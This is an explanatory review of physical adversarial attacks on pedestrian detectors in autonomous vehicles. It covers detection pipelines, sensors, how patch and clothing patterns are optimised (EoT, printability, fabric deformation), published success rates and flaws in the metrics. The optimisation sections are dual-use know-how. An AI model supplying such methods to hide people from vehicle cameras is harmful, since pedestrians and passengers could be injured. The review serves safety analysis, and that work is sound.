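# Physical evasion attacks on pedestrian detection and the safety of autonomous vehicles

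## Pedestrian detection and evasion attacks

Pedestrian detection is the automatic finding of people in the output of a camera or another sensor. Cars use it to decide when to brake, and surveillance systems use it to count, follow or flag people. The detectors are neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of images in which someone has drawn a box around every person. The network learns which arrangements of colour, edge and shape are associated with the boxes, rather than a definition of a person, so an arrangement that never occurred in training can cause it to make mistakes. An evasion attack is a deliberate change to the scene that exploits this weakness to make a trained detector miss something that is there. In a typical case, a pedestrian wears a shirt printed with a computed pattern, and the detector fails to report them even though they are in plain view of any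 human driver.

Several steps lie between a missed detection and a collision, and some of them can correct the error.

### From a camera frame to a list of people

A frame reaches the detector as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, write what comes out as a set of N candidates:

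f(x) = {(B₁, Y₁, c₁), …, (B_N, Y_N, c_N)}

Here x is the image, B gives the coordinates of a rectangular box, Y is a label such as "person" or "car", and c is the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that the detector assigns to each proposed object. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain objects and then classify them. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family do both in a single pass, which is faster and so suits live video. Both designs usually produce many more candidates than there are objects in the street.

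The program then drops every candidate box whose score falls below a threshold, which Yan and colleagues put at around 0.5 in most systems. Although the score looks like a probability, there is no guarantee that nine in ten boxes scoring 0.9 contain a person. At a threshold of 0.5, the program keeps a pedestrian whose best box scores 0.51 but drops one whose best box scores 0.49, however clear the picture. Engineers could lower the threshold, but the program would then detect more shadows and posters as people, and braking hard for a poster is also dangerous.

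Several of the surviving boxes usually sit on the same person. To find the duplicates, the program computes for each pair of boxes their intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is about 0.67.

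Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicate boxes around one object. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with that one exceeds a limit (typically 0.5, according to Yan and colleagues), and repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. In the example, if the two boxes score 0.91 and 0.84, NMS deletes the second. In crowds, two people standing close together can have boxes that overlap by more than the limit, and NMS then deletes one of them. The remaining boxes form the final list. An attacker can target the scores, the position of the boxes or the removal of duplicates, and the patch that Yan and colleagues computed targets all three.

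### From the list to the brakes

A surveillance system may send the list of detections straight to a recorder or an alarm. A car sends it first to the tracker, which matches each new box to the people already being tracked and estimates each person's speed and direction. If a box is missing, the tracker briefly projects that person's position along the last known course. A prediction module extends these courses a few seconds into the future. The planner picks a path and a speed that keep clear of them, and the controller turns the plan into commands for throttle, steering and brakes. Emergency braking in an ordinary car uses a shorter version of the same chain.

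In *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out that each module in this chain relies on the output of the one before it. The planner does not process images itself, so if a pedestrian is missing from the list for long enough and no other sensor fills the gap, the plan will not account for that pedestrian.

How long an error lasts matters a great deal. In their *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers and set out, for each attack, the conditions under which an error passes from one module to the next. They class an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames as only moderately continuous. That is enough to disturb a tracker, but misleading the prediction module requires an error in practically every frame, and a collision requires the error to be close to the car. These conditions are specialists' working rules,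 not measurements, though they fit the way trackers work. They also allow for a tracker doing harm by bridging the gaps in a flickering false object, as it would for a real one.

A simulation in *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how fooling a detector differs from changing a car's behavior. Simulated pedestrians wore shirts with a disguised stop-sign pattern, intended to add a false object rather than hide a real one. One wearer never stopped the car in ten runs, and two who stood still also failed. Two who walked along with the car, keeping the pattern in its view, brought it to a full stop in up to half the runs. Hiding a person may require fooling the detector for a longer or shorter time than creating a false sign does, but a single-frame result would not have predicted these outcomes.

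The discussion above assumes a driving system with separate modules. Some newer systems instead use a single network trained to turn sensor data into a trajectory. Zhang and colleagues leave these systems out of their analysis. Such a system may not produce a list of detected pedestrians to inspect.

### What each sensor measures

An ordinary camera is a passive sensor that records the light objects reflect, and a detector can pick out an object only if it differs enough from its background. Cameras capture colour and texture at high resolution and low cost, which makes them useful for reading traffic lights and signs and for most pedestrian detection. Their main weakness is darkness. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin closes at 11 pm, and according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, Elon Musk said the main reason was that pets are hard to see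 in the dark.

A thermal camera forms an image from the infrared radiation that objects emit, so it needs neither daylight nor headlights, and warm bodies tend to stand out. *Zoox gets more different with thermal cameras*, an account of an interview with the technology chief of the robotaxi company Zoox, reports that a thermal camera also shows a person through steam from a manhole, which can defeat an ordinary camera and lidar. The Zoox units in that account have a modest resolution of 640 by 480 pixels, about 0.3 million, against 17 million for the newest cameras on Waymo's robotaxis. Not all infrared cameras are thermal. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe automotive infrared sensors for wavelengths of 0.9 to 1.7 microns. These record mostly reflected light, as an ordinary camera does, rather than a person's own heat, which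 shows up at around ten microns.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface is about 30 metres away, and many thousands of these echoes form a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Lidar works equally well day and night, though heavy rain, fog and snow degrade it. Printed colours have little effect on the shape lidar measures, which is one reason to expect it to help against a patterned shirt. But a trained network still usually decides which clump of points is a person.

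Radar works similarly, using radio waves. It measures distance and direction, and it measures speed directly from the returning wave's frequency shift. Rain and darkness barely affect it. Its resolution is much lower than that of a camera or lidar, so it is better at detecting that something is there and moving than at identifying it.

Most robotaxis carry several of these sensors and combine their data into one estimate of the scene, a process called sensor fusion. The table gives approximate sensor counts for recent systems. The counts for Baidu, Zoox and Mercedes-Benz, and for Tesla's cameras, come from Gupta and Passerone, who call them indicative. The Waymo counts come from Waymo (2024).

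| System | Cameras | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 6th generation (robotaxi) | 13 | 4 | 6 | none listed |
| Zoox (robotaxi) | 14, thermal included | 8–12 | 8–20 | yes |
| Baidu Apollo RT6 (robotaxi) | 12 | 8 | 6 | none listed |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot (conditional automation) | 10 or more | 1 or more | 5 or more | none listed |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (driver assistance) | 8–11 | none | none | none |

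The thermal column is the least certain. Waymo's *Designed to deliver* (2021) announced thermal cameras for detecting people at night, but Waymo's (2026) description of its current system lists only cameras, lidar, radar and microphones. Driving Vision News' *Zoox Details 360° Vision System for Robotaxis* (2026) also omits thermal cameras, while The Robot Report quotes a Zoox representative who lists long-wave infrared among the three sensor types in each corner pod. The omission from a short trade article is weak evidence that Zoox lacks thermal cameras, and Gupta and Passerone's table matches the representative's account. The newest addition is Didi's R2 robotaxi in China, which has a thermal camera among its more than thirty sensors, according to Gasgoo's *Didi & Raytron Advance Thermal Imaging for Next-Gen Robotaxis in 2026* (2026), which the camera's supplier wrote.

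Tesla, by contrast, has relied on cameras alone since a transition that began in mid-2021, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Gupta and Passerone list a radar for Tesla, but NHTSA reviewed material from the company. The obstacles to an attack that works only on ordinary cameras are therefore very different in a Tesla and in a Waymo.

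### Attacks, hacks and ordinary failures

An evasion attack leaves the vehicle's software unchanged. Unlike breaking into the car's network or corrupting the detector's training images, it requires access to the street rather than to a computer. Patching a security hole does not prevent it, because the software is running as designed on an accurate picture of an unusual scene.

Detectors also miss people when nobody is trying to fool them, often enough that any account of attacks needs these failures as a baseline. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US body, tested the emergency braking of three 2023 cars by driving them at 25 mph toward a dummy crossing in the dark. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester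 avoided it in all but one. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like that on road workers' outfits, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all, and the institute could not explain why.

AAA (2025), the American motoring association, ran a similar test at the same speed with newer cars, models from 2024 and 2025, which avoided 60% of night-time collisions, compared with none in its 2019 test. High-visibility clothing made no difference by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Glare and dust impair camera-only systems to a comparable degree. NHTSA counted nine Tesla crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal, and was still asking the company for data in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

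A road worker's reflective jacket and an adversarial shirt can thus have the same effect on the same car, but only the shirt's pattern was computed for that purpose. Intent matters legally, and it matters to engineers because an attacker looks for the worst case, whereas bad weather occurs by chance. Gupta and Passerone accordingly treat rain, fog and poor light as conditions that can strengthen or mask an attack, not as attacks themselves. A pattern that fails at noon may succeed at dusk, when the detector's scores are already low.

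### What the attacker knows and controls

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, what they can touch and what they want. Attacks are usually divided by knowledge into white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the inside of the target model, and black-box attacks, in which they do not. Yan and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who can observe only the detector's final output.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the whole vehicle, as well as about the detector. This distinction matters when reading any claim of success. Anyone can download a YOLO detector and study all its parameters, which makes an attack on it white-box but reveals nothing about a particular car's tracker, other sensors or braking logic. Carmakers do not generally publish their detectors, so an attacker in the street would most likely have to compute a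 pattern on a public model and hope that it transfers, meaning that an attack computed on one model or dataset works on another. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues took this approach, but they also knew some of the specifications of the simulated car's camera, so they class their attack on the vehicle as "gray-box".

Gupta and Passerone classify an attacker's access as physical, remote or privileged. The attacks discussed here need only physical access, using a garment, an object by the road or a source of heat. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack a camera as low, with a printed patch as their example, and the capability needed to attack lidar and radar as higher, because those attacks require lasers or radio equipment. The ratings cover access and equipment, not whether the patch still works on a real street, where the attacker cannot control the car's speed, its angle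 of approach or the light.

### Who is endangered

A car may fail to detect a person wearing an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to change a detector's output when it appears on camera. The risk falls mainly on the wearer, with a smaller risk to passengers and following traffic if the car reacts late. Someone who alters the scene can endanger other people, who have not consented and may have no way of noticing. Gupta and Passerone cite an attack that uses objects placed in the surroundings, away from the road user the detector is supposed to find. Parker (2026), in *Not a Software Bug or Hack*, reports on a study from the NDSS 2026 security symposium in which heat sources in the scene, natural or deliberately placed, could make a thermal camera lose a pedestrian without access to the vehicle's software.

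A wearer may want to keep their privacy from surveillance cameras, protest, make art, test a system, or stage an accident to claim compensation. A person who tampers with the scene may want to injure someone, discredit or extort a robotaxi operator, or just see what happens.

Few of the reasons for wearing clothing that evades detection involve wanting a car to fail to detect the wearer. Such clothing is more likely to create a road hazard as a side effect, when somebody buys a garment to avoid cameras in a shopping street and then crosses the road in it. A person who borrows such a jacket, or buys it second-hand because the print looks good, faces the same risk without having chosen it, much like the victim of a stranger's tampering.

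## How printed patches and clothing suppress a detection

Engineers train a detector by adjusting its internal weights until its boxes match the labelled ones. An attacker computes an adversarial pattern by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the pattern's pixels instead. Both use backpropagation, which in training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the detector's error. The attacker uses it to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the detector's confidence score for a person. A program shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the process until the score stops falling.

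Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, were the first to use a printed pattern to suppress the detection of people. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which all have the same shape and nearly the same colours. People vary in build, clothing and pose, so a pattern computed on one photograph would probably fail on the next. Thys and colleagues therefore used a large collection of photographs. They ran the detector once to find the people, pasted the current version of the pattern onto each of them, ran the detector again, and adjusted the pattern to lower the remaining person scores. They used the detector's own boxes as labels, so nobody had to label the photographs by hand.

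### The objective

Most attacks of this kind solve some version of one problem:

p* = arg min_p { E_{x∼D, t∼T} [ S( f( x ⊕ t(p) ) ) ] + λ R(p) }

Here p is the pattern, a grid of pixel colours, and p* is the pattern that minimizes the expression in braces. The photograph x comes from a collection D, and t is a simulated viewing condition, such as a tilt or a change of light, drawn at random from a set T. The sign ⊕ means pasting, so x ⊕ t(p) is the photograph with the altered pattern on the person. The detector f returns candidate boxes with their scores, and S combines the person scores into one number. E is the expected value, in practice an average over many random draws of x and t. R is a penalty for patterns that would print badly, and λ is the weight of that penalty.

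The program needs access to the internals of the detector f to calculate the pixel corrections, so this step is white-box even if the attacker then relies on transfer to a different detector.

### One surviving box is enough

Suppose a detector proposes three heavily overlapping boxes on one pedestrian, with scores of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.40, and the threshold is 0.5. Without an attack, the threshold removes the box at 0.40, NMS deletes the box at 0.81 as a duplicate, and the final list contains one person. If an attacker pushes only the 0.92 below the threshold, NMS keeps the box at 0.81 because it no longer overlaps a higher-scoring box. To hide the pedestrian, all three scores must end up below 0.5. If a pattern lowers them to 0.30, 0.55 and 0.20, the box at 0.55 survives and the pedestrian is still on the list.

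This is why the choice of S matters. The failed attack lowered the mean score from 0.71 to 0.35. A different pattern that produced scores of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.46 would have a higher mean, 0.47, but would hide the person. A program that minimised the plain mean would therefore pick the pattern that fails. Thys and colleagues used the maximum score instead, which ranks the two patterns correctly (0.55 against 0.48). Yan and colleagues average only the person candidates that score above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the box at 0.55 would remain in the average, and the program would keep trying to lower its score.

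A score of 0.48 is just below the detection threshold. A slightly brighter sky or a half-turn of the shoulders could raise it back above the threshold, and a printed pattern is subject to many such changes.

### Why a printed pattern loses strength

The optimisation can use any detail that lowers the detection score, including single pixels and exact shades. Printing, fabric, the camera lens and the weather alter many of these details before the image reaches the detector. *AdvReal* (2025), which presents an attack computed on flat photographs and 3D models together, attributes the loss of effectiveness to the variety of human bodies and poses, changes of viewing angle, and physical effects such as lighting and folds in clothing. Researchers can partly compensate for most of these effects by modelling each change that occurs between the digital file and the camera.

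The most general technique is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages over t in the formula above. Athalye and colleagues introduced it for rigid objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that fooled an image classifier. At every step, the program randomly rotates, rescales, brightens, darkens or blurs the pattern before pasting it into the image. Suppose one pattern gives a detection score of 0.10 when the wearer faces the camera and 0.80 when they turn a little, while another gives 0.40 both times. The averages are 0.45 and 0.40, so the program picks the second pattern, which hides the person in both positions. EoT covers only the simulated conditions, and it improves the pattern's average performance without guaranteeing that it works in the worst case.

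Smoothness is part of the penalty R. Thys and colleagues measured it by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ_{i,j} √( (p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})² )

A pattern of fine speckle has a higher total variation than one made of broad patches of colour. From a few metres away, a camera blends neighbouring specks into one pixel, so a pattern that depends on them loses its effect with distance.

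Printers also cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. The non-printability score compares each pixel with a set C of colours that a printer can produce, and adds up the distances to the nearest one:

NPS(p) = Σ_{pixels} min_{c∈C} | p_pixel − c |

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, found this score awkward to balance against the other terms, so they measured how printing changes colours instead. They printed a palette on a shirt and fitted a function that predicts the printed colour from the digital one. They then used this function to optimise the pattern as it would look after printing.

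Cloth brings a further difficulty, because it bends. Rotating and rescaling a flat square does not produce a crease across the stomach. Xu and colleagues filmed people walking in a shirt with a checkerboard print, followed the corners of the squares from frame to frame, and described the movement with a thin plate spline. This is a mathematical mapping that carries a set of control points to new positions and bends everything between them smoothly, roughly as a thin metal sheet would bend. Their simulated condition was thus a chain that follows the physical order of events:

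t(p) = t_view( t_colour( t_bend(p) ) )

Printing changes a pattern's colours, the fabric bends it, and its appearance on camera varies with angle and light. To measure how much it helps to account for the bending, researchers made one shirt whose pattern was computed with a model of the fabric and another computed without it. Against YOLOv2, the shirt made with the model hid its wearer in 57% of filmed frames, compared with 37% for the other.

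Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that adding simulated weather to the optimisation did not reliably help and sometimes produced weaker patterns. They also compared patterns on the roof of a car with patterns laid around it. In digital tests, the patterns around the car worked best, reducing the detector's objectness score by about 86% on average. After printing, the roof patterns worked better, which Woo and Lee attribute to their being more consistently visible. Detecting cars from the air is a different problem from detecting pedestrians from the road, but the result is a reason not to assume that attacks will rank the same way in physical tests as in digital ones.

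### From a held board to whole outfits

The 2019 attack targeted YOLOv2, which gives each candidate box an objectness score for whether it contains any object and a class score for what kind of object it is. Thys and colleagues designed patterns to lower the objectness score, the class score, or the product of the two, and pasted them into the Inria pedestrian photographs. Relative to its detections in the unaltered photographs, the detector still found 77.58% of the people when the pattern targeted the class score, 39.31% when it targeted the product, and 26.46% when it targeted objectness. A square of random noise left 87.14%, so covering part of the body accounts for about 13 points of the drop. Patterns targeting the class score tended to shift the classification from "person" towards another class. One pattern, computed on the product, resembled a teddy bear, which is one of the detector's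 classes.

Thys and colleagues filmed someone holding the printed pattern on a board in front of their body, but did not report a success rate for the printed version. It generally seemed to work as long as the person held the board where the program had placed the pattern during optimisation. They suggested that a T-shirt print might be possible with a good enough simulation of clothing.

Xu and colleagues tested that idea within months. Printed on a shirt, the 2019 pattern hid a walking person from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames, while their own pattern did so in 57%. When the patterns were pasted in digitally, the rates had been 24% and 74%. They counted a frame only if the detector missed the wearer but still found the person in ordinary clothes nearby, which excludes frames where detection was poor across the scene. Their shirt did better indoors (64%) than outdoors (47%), and it succeeded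 in 54% of frames at a busy crossroads. When the wearer sat down and hid part of the print, success fell to 32%. The shirt worked up to about 20 degrees off the frontal view, but success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond seven metres the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

A patch printed on the chest works less well from the side because the camera sees only a strip of it, and the patch was not optimised to work as a strip. Covering the garment in copies does not fully solve this, since the camera then sees fragments of several copies. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for a texture in which any piece of sufficient size is effective. They trained a network to generate such textures and then optimised a repeating unit whose opposite edges join up. During the optimisation, they cut out random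 pieces, including some that ran across the joins, so that the texture would work when only part of it was visible.

In digital tests, the intact 2019 patch lowered average precision, a summary measure of detection quality, from 1.0 on clean images to 0.352. Random cut-outs from a tiled version of that patch lost most of the effect, lowering it only to 0.827. Random cut-outs from the new texture lowered it to 0.362.

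Hu and colleagues then had a tailor make garments from the printed cloth, and filmed three people turning slowly in a circle two metres from the camera. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds, the success rate against YOLOv2 was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for random colours. The effect was stronger when more of the cloth was visible, so the success rate dipped when the wearer stood side-on. They also computed separate textures for other detectors, with success rates of 93% against Faster R-CNN and 70% against YOLOv3, though they shrank the images to half size for the YOLOv3 test. The clothes were so garish that a guard watching the monitor would have noticed them at once.

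The following year the same group turned to camouflage, a pattern people already wear. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) restricted the program to a few colours in irregular patches and let it choose where the patches went. They rendered a 3D figure in a T-shirt and trousers, seen from many directions against real backgrounds, where they had previously pasted squares onto photographs. They then corrected the print through the whole rendering process.

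Creases are hard to simulate on a garment's printed pattern because tailors cut the garment from flat pieces. The front and back of a shirt meet at the side seam but may lie far apart on the flat print. If the program stretches the flat print to imitate a crease, colours from the back can end up on a sleeve. The researchers therefore kept a second map of the garment, in which points that touch on the body also touch, warped the pattern there, and transferred the result to the printable version. Together with random deformation of the 3D figure, this step had a much bigger effect than Xu's fabric model. Printed clothes computed with both kinds of deformation evaded Faster R-CNN in 85.94% of images, compared with 19.27% for clothes computed without them and none for random camouflage.

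The camouflage looked close to normal. When 93 people rated how natural several shirts looked on a scale from 1 to 7, the adversarial camouflage got 4.89, significantly more than the other adversarial patterns, and two ordinary shirts got 5.05 and 6.08. When Hu and colleagues gave the program more freedom, the attack grew stronger but the print looked less like camouflage. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, later dropped the camouflage requirement, let the program set every pixel, and reached 96.06% against an undefended Faster R-CNN. They also shifted the print by a random amount at each step, which would make it tolerate some error in cutting and sewing. Their figure is not directly comparable with the 85.94%, because they required a closer match between box and person before counting a detection, which makes it easier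 for an attack to succeed.

### How the older patterns do on newer detectors

The percentages above are for YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, which are old designs, and the older patterns are much less effective against a newer one. *AdvReal* reports that in physical tests against YOLOv12, a detector from 2025, the 2022 texture succeeded in only 19.70% of cases. AdvReal's own pattern, which combines real photographs of many people with a 3D model of folding cloth, succeeded in 70.13%. YOLOv12 can therefore still be evaded, but an attacker has to do more work.

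Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) make the most informative comparison in *AdvTiles*. They build camouflage from small tiles and let a program choose each tile's appearance and its place on the garment, so that it can change one region without disturbing the rest. They tested this camouflage and the earlier patterns digitally on YOLOv5, using a rendered figure placed in street scenes from a driving dataset, with simulated sun, rain, dusk and night. They also tested several of the earlier patterns repeated over all of the clothing.

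| Pattern | Success as first applied | Success when repeated over the whole outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage, not optimised | 12.8% | not tested |
| Held-board patch (2019) | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| All-round texture (2022) | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| Camouflage clothing (2023) | 73.6% | not tested |
| AdvReal (2025) | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| AdvTiles (2026) | 97.5% | not tested |

As a single patch, the 2019 pattern did no better than unoptimised camouflage. When the patterns cover the whole outfit (right-hand column), the 2022 texture, which was designed for such coverage, matches the newest method, and even the 2019 patch reaches 62%. Much of the apparent progress since 2019 therefore comes from covering more of the body. Wang and colleagues' main contribution is a pattern that looks like camouflage. Their pattern also had an advantage in this test because they had computed it on images made in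 the same way.

The researchers also sewed the clothes, and report success above 90% at most viewing angles in physical tests, where ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In simulation, success fell from 95.9% at three metres to 60.8% at nine, a distance that a car at 25 mph covers in 0.8 seconds. Over the same range, the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, because the detector misses more small figures anyway. The attack's advantage over random camouflage therefore shrank from about 79 points to 29.

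### TriPatch and the three losses

For TriPatch, Yan and colleagues kept to a patch worn on the body but changed what the program minimises. The patch targets scores, box positions and the removal of duplicates. They argue that the parts of a detector compensate for one another, so if an attack lowers only the scores, the part that places the boxes still works and later steps may recover a valid detection. They therefore minimise a weighted sum of three losses, plus a term that keeps the pattern smooth and moderate in brightness.

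The confidence loss is the mean described earlier, taken over the person candidates that score above a cut-off:

L_det = mean_n c_n

The box loss multiplies each candidate's score by its overlap with the true box B* of each person in the image:

L_box = mean_{n,m} IoU(B_n, B*_m) · c_n

A candidate that overlaps the true box by 0.9 and scores 0.8 contributes 0.72. The program can halve that by sliding the box partly off the person or by halving the score. These outcomes are very different for a car, because a badly placed box still marks a pedestrian roughly where the pedestrian is. Hu and colleagues warned in 2023 that a detector may draw a much too large box around someone it has clearly detected.

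The NMS loss runs over pairs of the highest-scoring boxes:

L_nms = mean_{i,j} φ( IoU(B_i, B_j) − τ ) · c_i · c_j, with φ(u) = log(1 + eᵘ)

Here τ is the overlap limit above which NMS deletes a duplicate, and φ is a smooth function that rises with the overlap.

On the Inria photographs, with the detector's results on clean images again counted as 100%, TriPatch reduced mean average precision to 6.95% on YOLOv9, 7.42% on YOLOv8 and 28.40% on Faster R-CNN. In the same comparison, the 2019 method reduced it to 15.78%, 16.24% and 39.41%. On the older YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, TriPatch's advantage over the 2019 method was under two percentage points. Yan and colleagues computed each of these patches on the detector it then attacked, so the results apply to a well-informed attacker. They write that the attack is generally stronger on Inria than on MS-COCO, a more varied image collection, but when patches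 attacked the detector they were computed on, the reported results show a stronger attack on MS-COCO in all eight cases.

In the physical tests, volunteers wore printed patches in offices, corridors and places with cluttered backgrounds. The system detected them without a patch but not with one. One measured series had 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The attack succeeded most often between 1 and 1.5 metres, and its success rate stayed fairly high at 30 degrees to either side. The longest distance in the series was 1.5 metres, which may be realistic for a camera over a doorway but has little bearing on a car that has to start braking much further away.

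Yan and colleagues removed the three losses one at a time in tests on YOLOv5, and the attack got weaker each time. They conclude that the losses work together. The ablation supports the claim that each loss helps, but it cannot show why, and their explanation of the NMS loss looks wrong.

Penalising overlap should make NMS delete fewer boxes, although the paper says it helps NMS remove them. NMS deletes a box when its overlap with a higher-scoring box exceeds a limit. For example, two boxes with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 and an overlap of 0.8 give a loss of about 0.48, and with a limit of 0.5, NMS deletes one of them. If they move apart until the overlap is 0.3, the loss improves to about 0.33, but NMS keeps both. The paper also says that the term can push overlaps above the limit, but minimising the term cannot have this effect, because φ only rises with overlap.

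Two earlier attacks used this same effect for the opposite purpose. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) raised the scores and shrank the boxes until they hardly overlapped, so NMS let nearly all of them through and the detector's output filled with false objects. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) did something similar to slow a detector down. When the boxes overlap little, NMS discards fewer candidates in each round and needs more rounds. In one video test, the frame rate dropped from about 40 per second to about 16.

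Even a perfect attack on non-maximum suppression (NMS) could not hide a person standing alone, because NMS always keeps the highest-scoring box above the threshold. The attack could remove a person's last box only in a crowd, where a neighbour's box can suppress it.

The term more likely helps because of the factor c_i · c_j. Completely separating two identical boxes only about halves the loss, whereas halving both scores cuts it to a quarter, and reducing them to zero removes it. The term would then act mostly as a second confidence loss, concentrated on the highest-scoring boxes, which a mean over all candidates can neglect, like the one at 0.55 in the example above. Scattered boxes could also make the attack look more effective than it is, because a box away from any person counts as a false alarm and lowers average precision without hiding anyone. Yan and colleagues do not report box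 counts before and after NMS, or a rerun of the attack with the scores in this term held constant, either of which would separate these explanations.

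## How attack success is measured and how far it carries over

TriPatch reports average precision, which falls both when a detector misses people and when it draws boxes in the wrong places. Many other studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which no correct detection remains. Each study has its own rule for how closely a box must fit a person to be correct, so the same attack can get very different rates. When *AdvReal* tested its own pattern against Faster R-CNN, the success rate was 99.57% under one definition and 6.71% under another.

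### Average precision

Precision P is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall R is the share of people it finds:

P = TP / (TP + FP), R = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of correct boxes, FP the number of boxes that match nobody, and FN the number of people without a correct box. A box normally needs an IoU of at least 0.5 with the labelled box to be correct. To calculate average precision (AP), a program ranks all the boxes by confidence score and works down the list. Each time a box raises the recall, the program notes the precision at that point and weights it by the size of the rise:

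AP = Σ_k (R_k − R_{k−1}) P_k

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all object classes. If "person" is the only class, the two are the same.

Suppose a street has two pedestrians and the detector finds both, so AP is 1. An attack then adds one false box, with a score between those of the two correct boxes. The first correct box raises recall to 0.5 at a precision of 1, and the second raises it to 1 at a precision of 2/3, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. AP has dropped by about 17 points even though the detector still finds both people.

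### When part of a person is enough

ASR ignores false boxes. If N is the number of people, then

ASR = 1 − TP / N

It still depends on the IoU threshold, though. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual threshold exaggerates the danger. They propose the practical attack success rate (PASR), which is the share of images in which at least one person is hidden. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps theirs at all (an IoU of 0).

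If a pedestrian fills a box 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, and a detector returns only the top 60 by 60, the boxes share 3,600 pixels and together cover 10,800, so the IoU is 0.33. This counts as a successful attack under ASR but a failed one under PASR. Cao and colleagues consider such cases harmless because a car could still brake for the head and shoulders. They did not test this with a braking system, and it may not always hold. A system that infers distance from the height of a box would place this pedestrian at three times the true distance and might brake late.

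Two studies, *AdvReal* and *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect of the threshold directly in digital tests against Faster R-CNN. *VFACamou* presents camouflage designed to prevent detection from drones. T-SEA, in the second row, is a 2023 attack intended to transfer well between detectors.

| Pattern | Tested in | Success at IoU 0.1 | at IoU 0.3 | at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
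| Plain white patch | AdvReal | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| T-SEA | AdvReal | 0.22% | 0.43% | 67.10% |
| AdvReal | AdvReal | 6.71% | 43.94% | 99.57% |
| All-round texture (2022) | VFACamou | 12.08% | 37.22% | 62.20% |
| VFACamou | VFACamou | 93.02% | 93.34% | 93.18% |

At an IoU threshold of 0.1, which is close to PASR's standard, T-SEA does no better than a white patch. Its 67% success rate at the usual threshold comes almost entirely from cases where the detector draws a box in roughly the right place but with a poor fit. The VFACamou pattern's success rate hardly changes with the threshold, perhaps because its designers minimised the overlap itself. Very strict thresholds are also misleading. At 0.9, even the white patch counts as a success in 53.90% of cases, because Faster R-CNN seldom draws a box that fits so closely.

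### What PASR gets wrong

PASR counts an image as a successful attack if the detector misses even one person in it. Suppose an image shows five people and the detector misses each with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A dataset with more people per image therefore gives a higher PASR, even if the pattern is equally effective on each wearer.

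The results of Cao and colleagues show this effect. For any one person, PASR's test is harder to pass than ASR's, because it requires that no box touch the person, not just that no box be correct. Yet on YOLOv3, a patch of random noise has a higher PASR (16.99%) than ASR (12.09%). The difference must come from counting images instead of people.

The opposite error occurs when people stand close together. If a detector misses a child but draws a box around the adult beside them, and that box overlaps the child by a few pixels, PASR counts the attack as a failure. PASR also does not distinguish a pedestrian in the car's path from one on a distant pavement. The paper justifies the metric on the grounds that missing even one pedestrian can be fatal. That is a good reason to report such misses, but PASR does not show which of them matter for safety.

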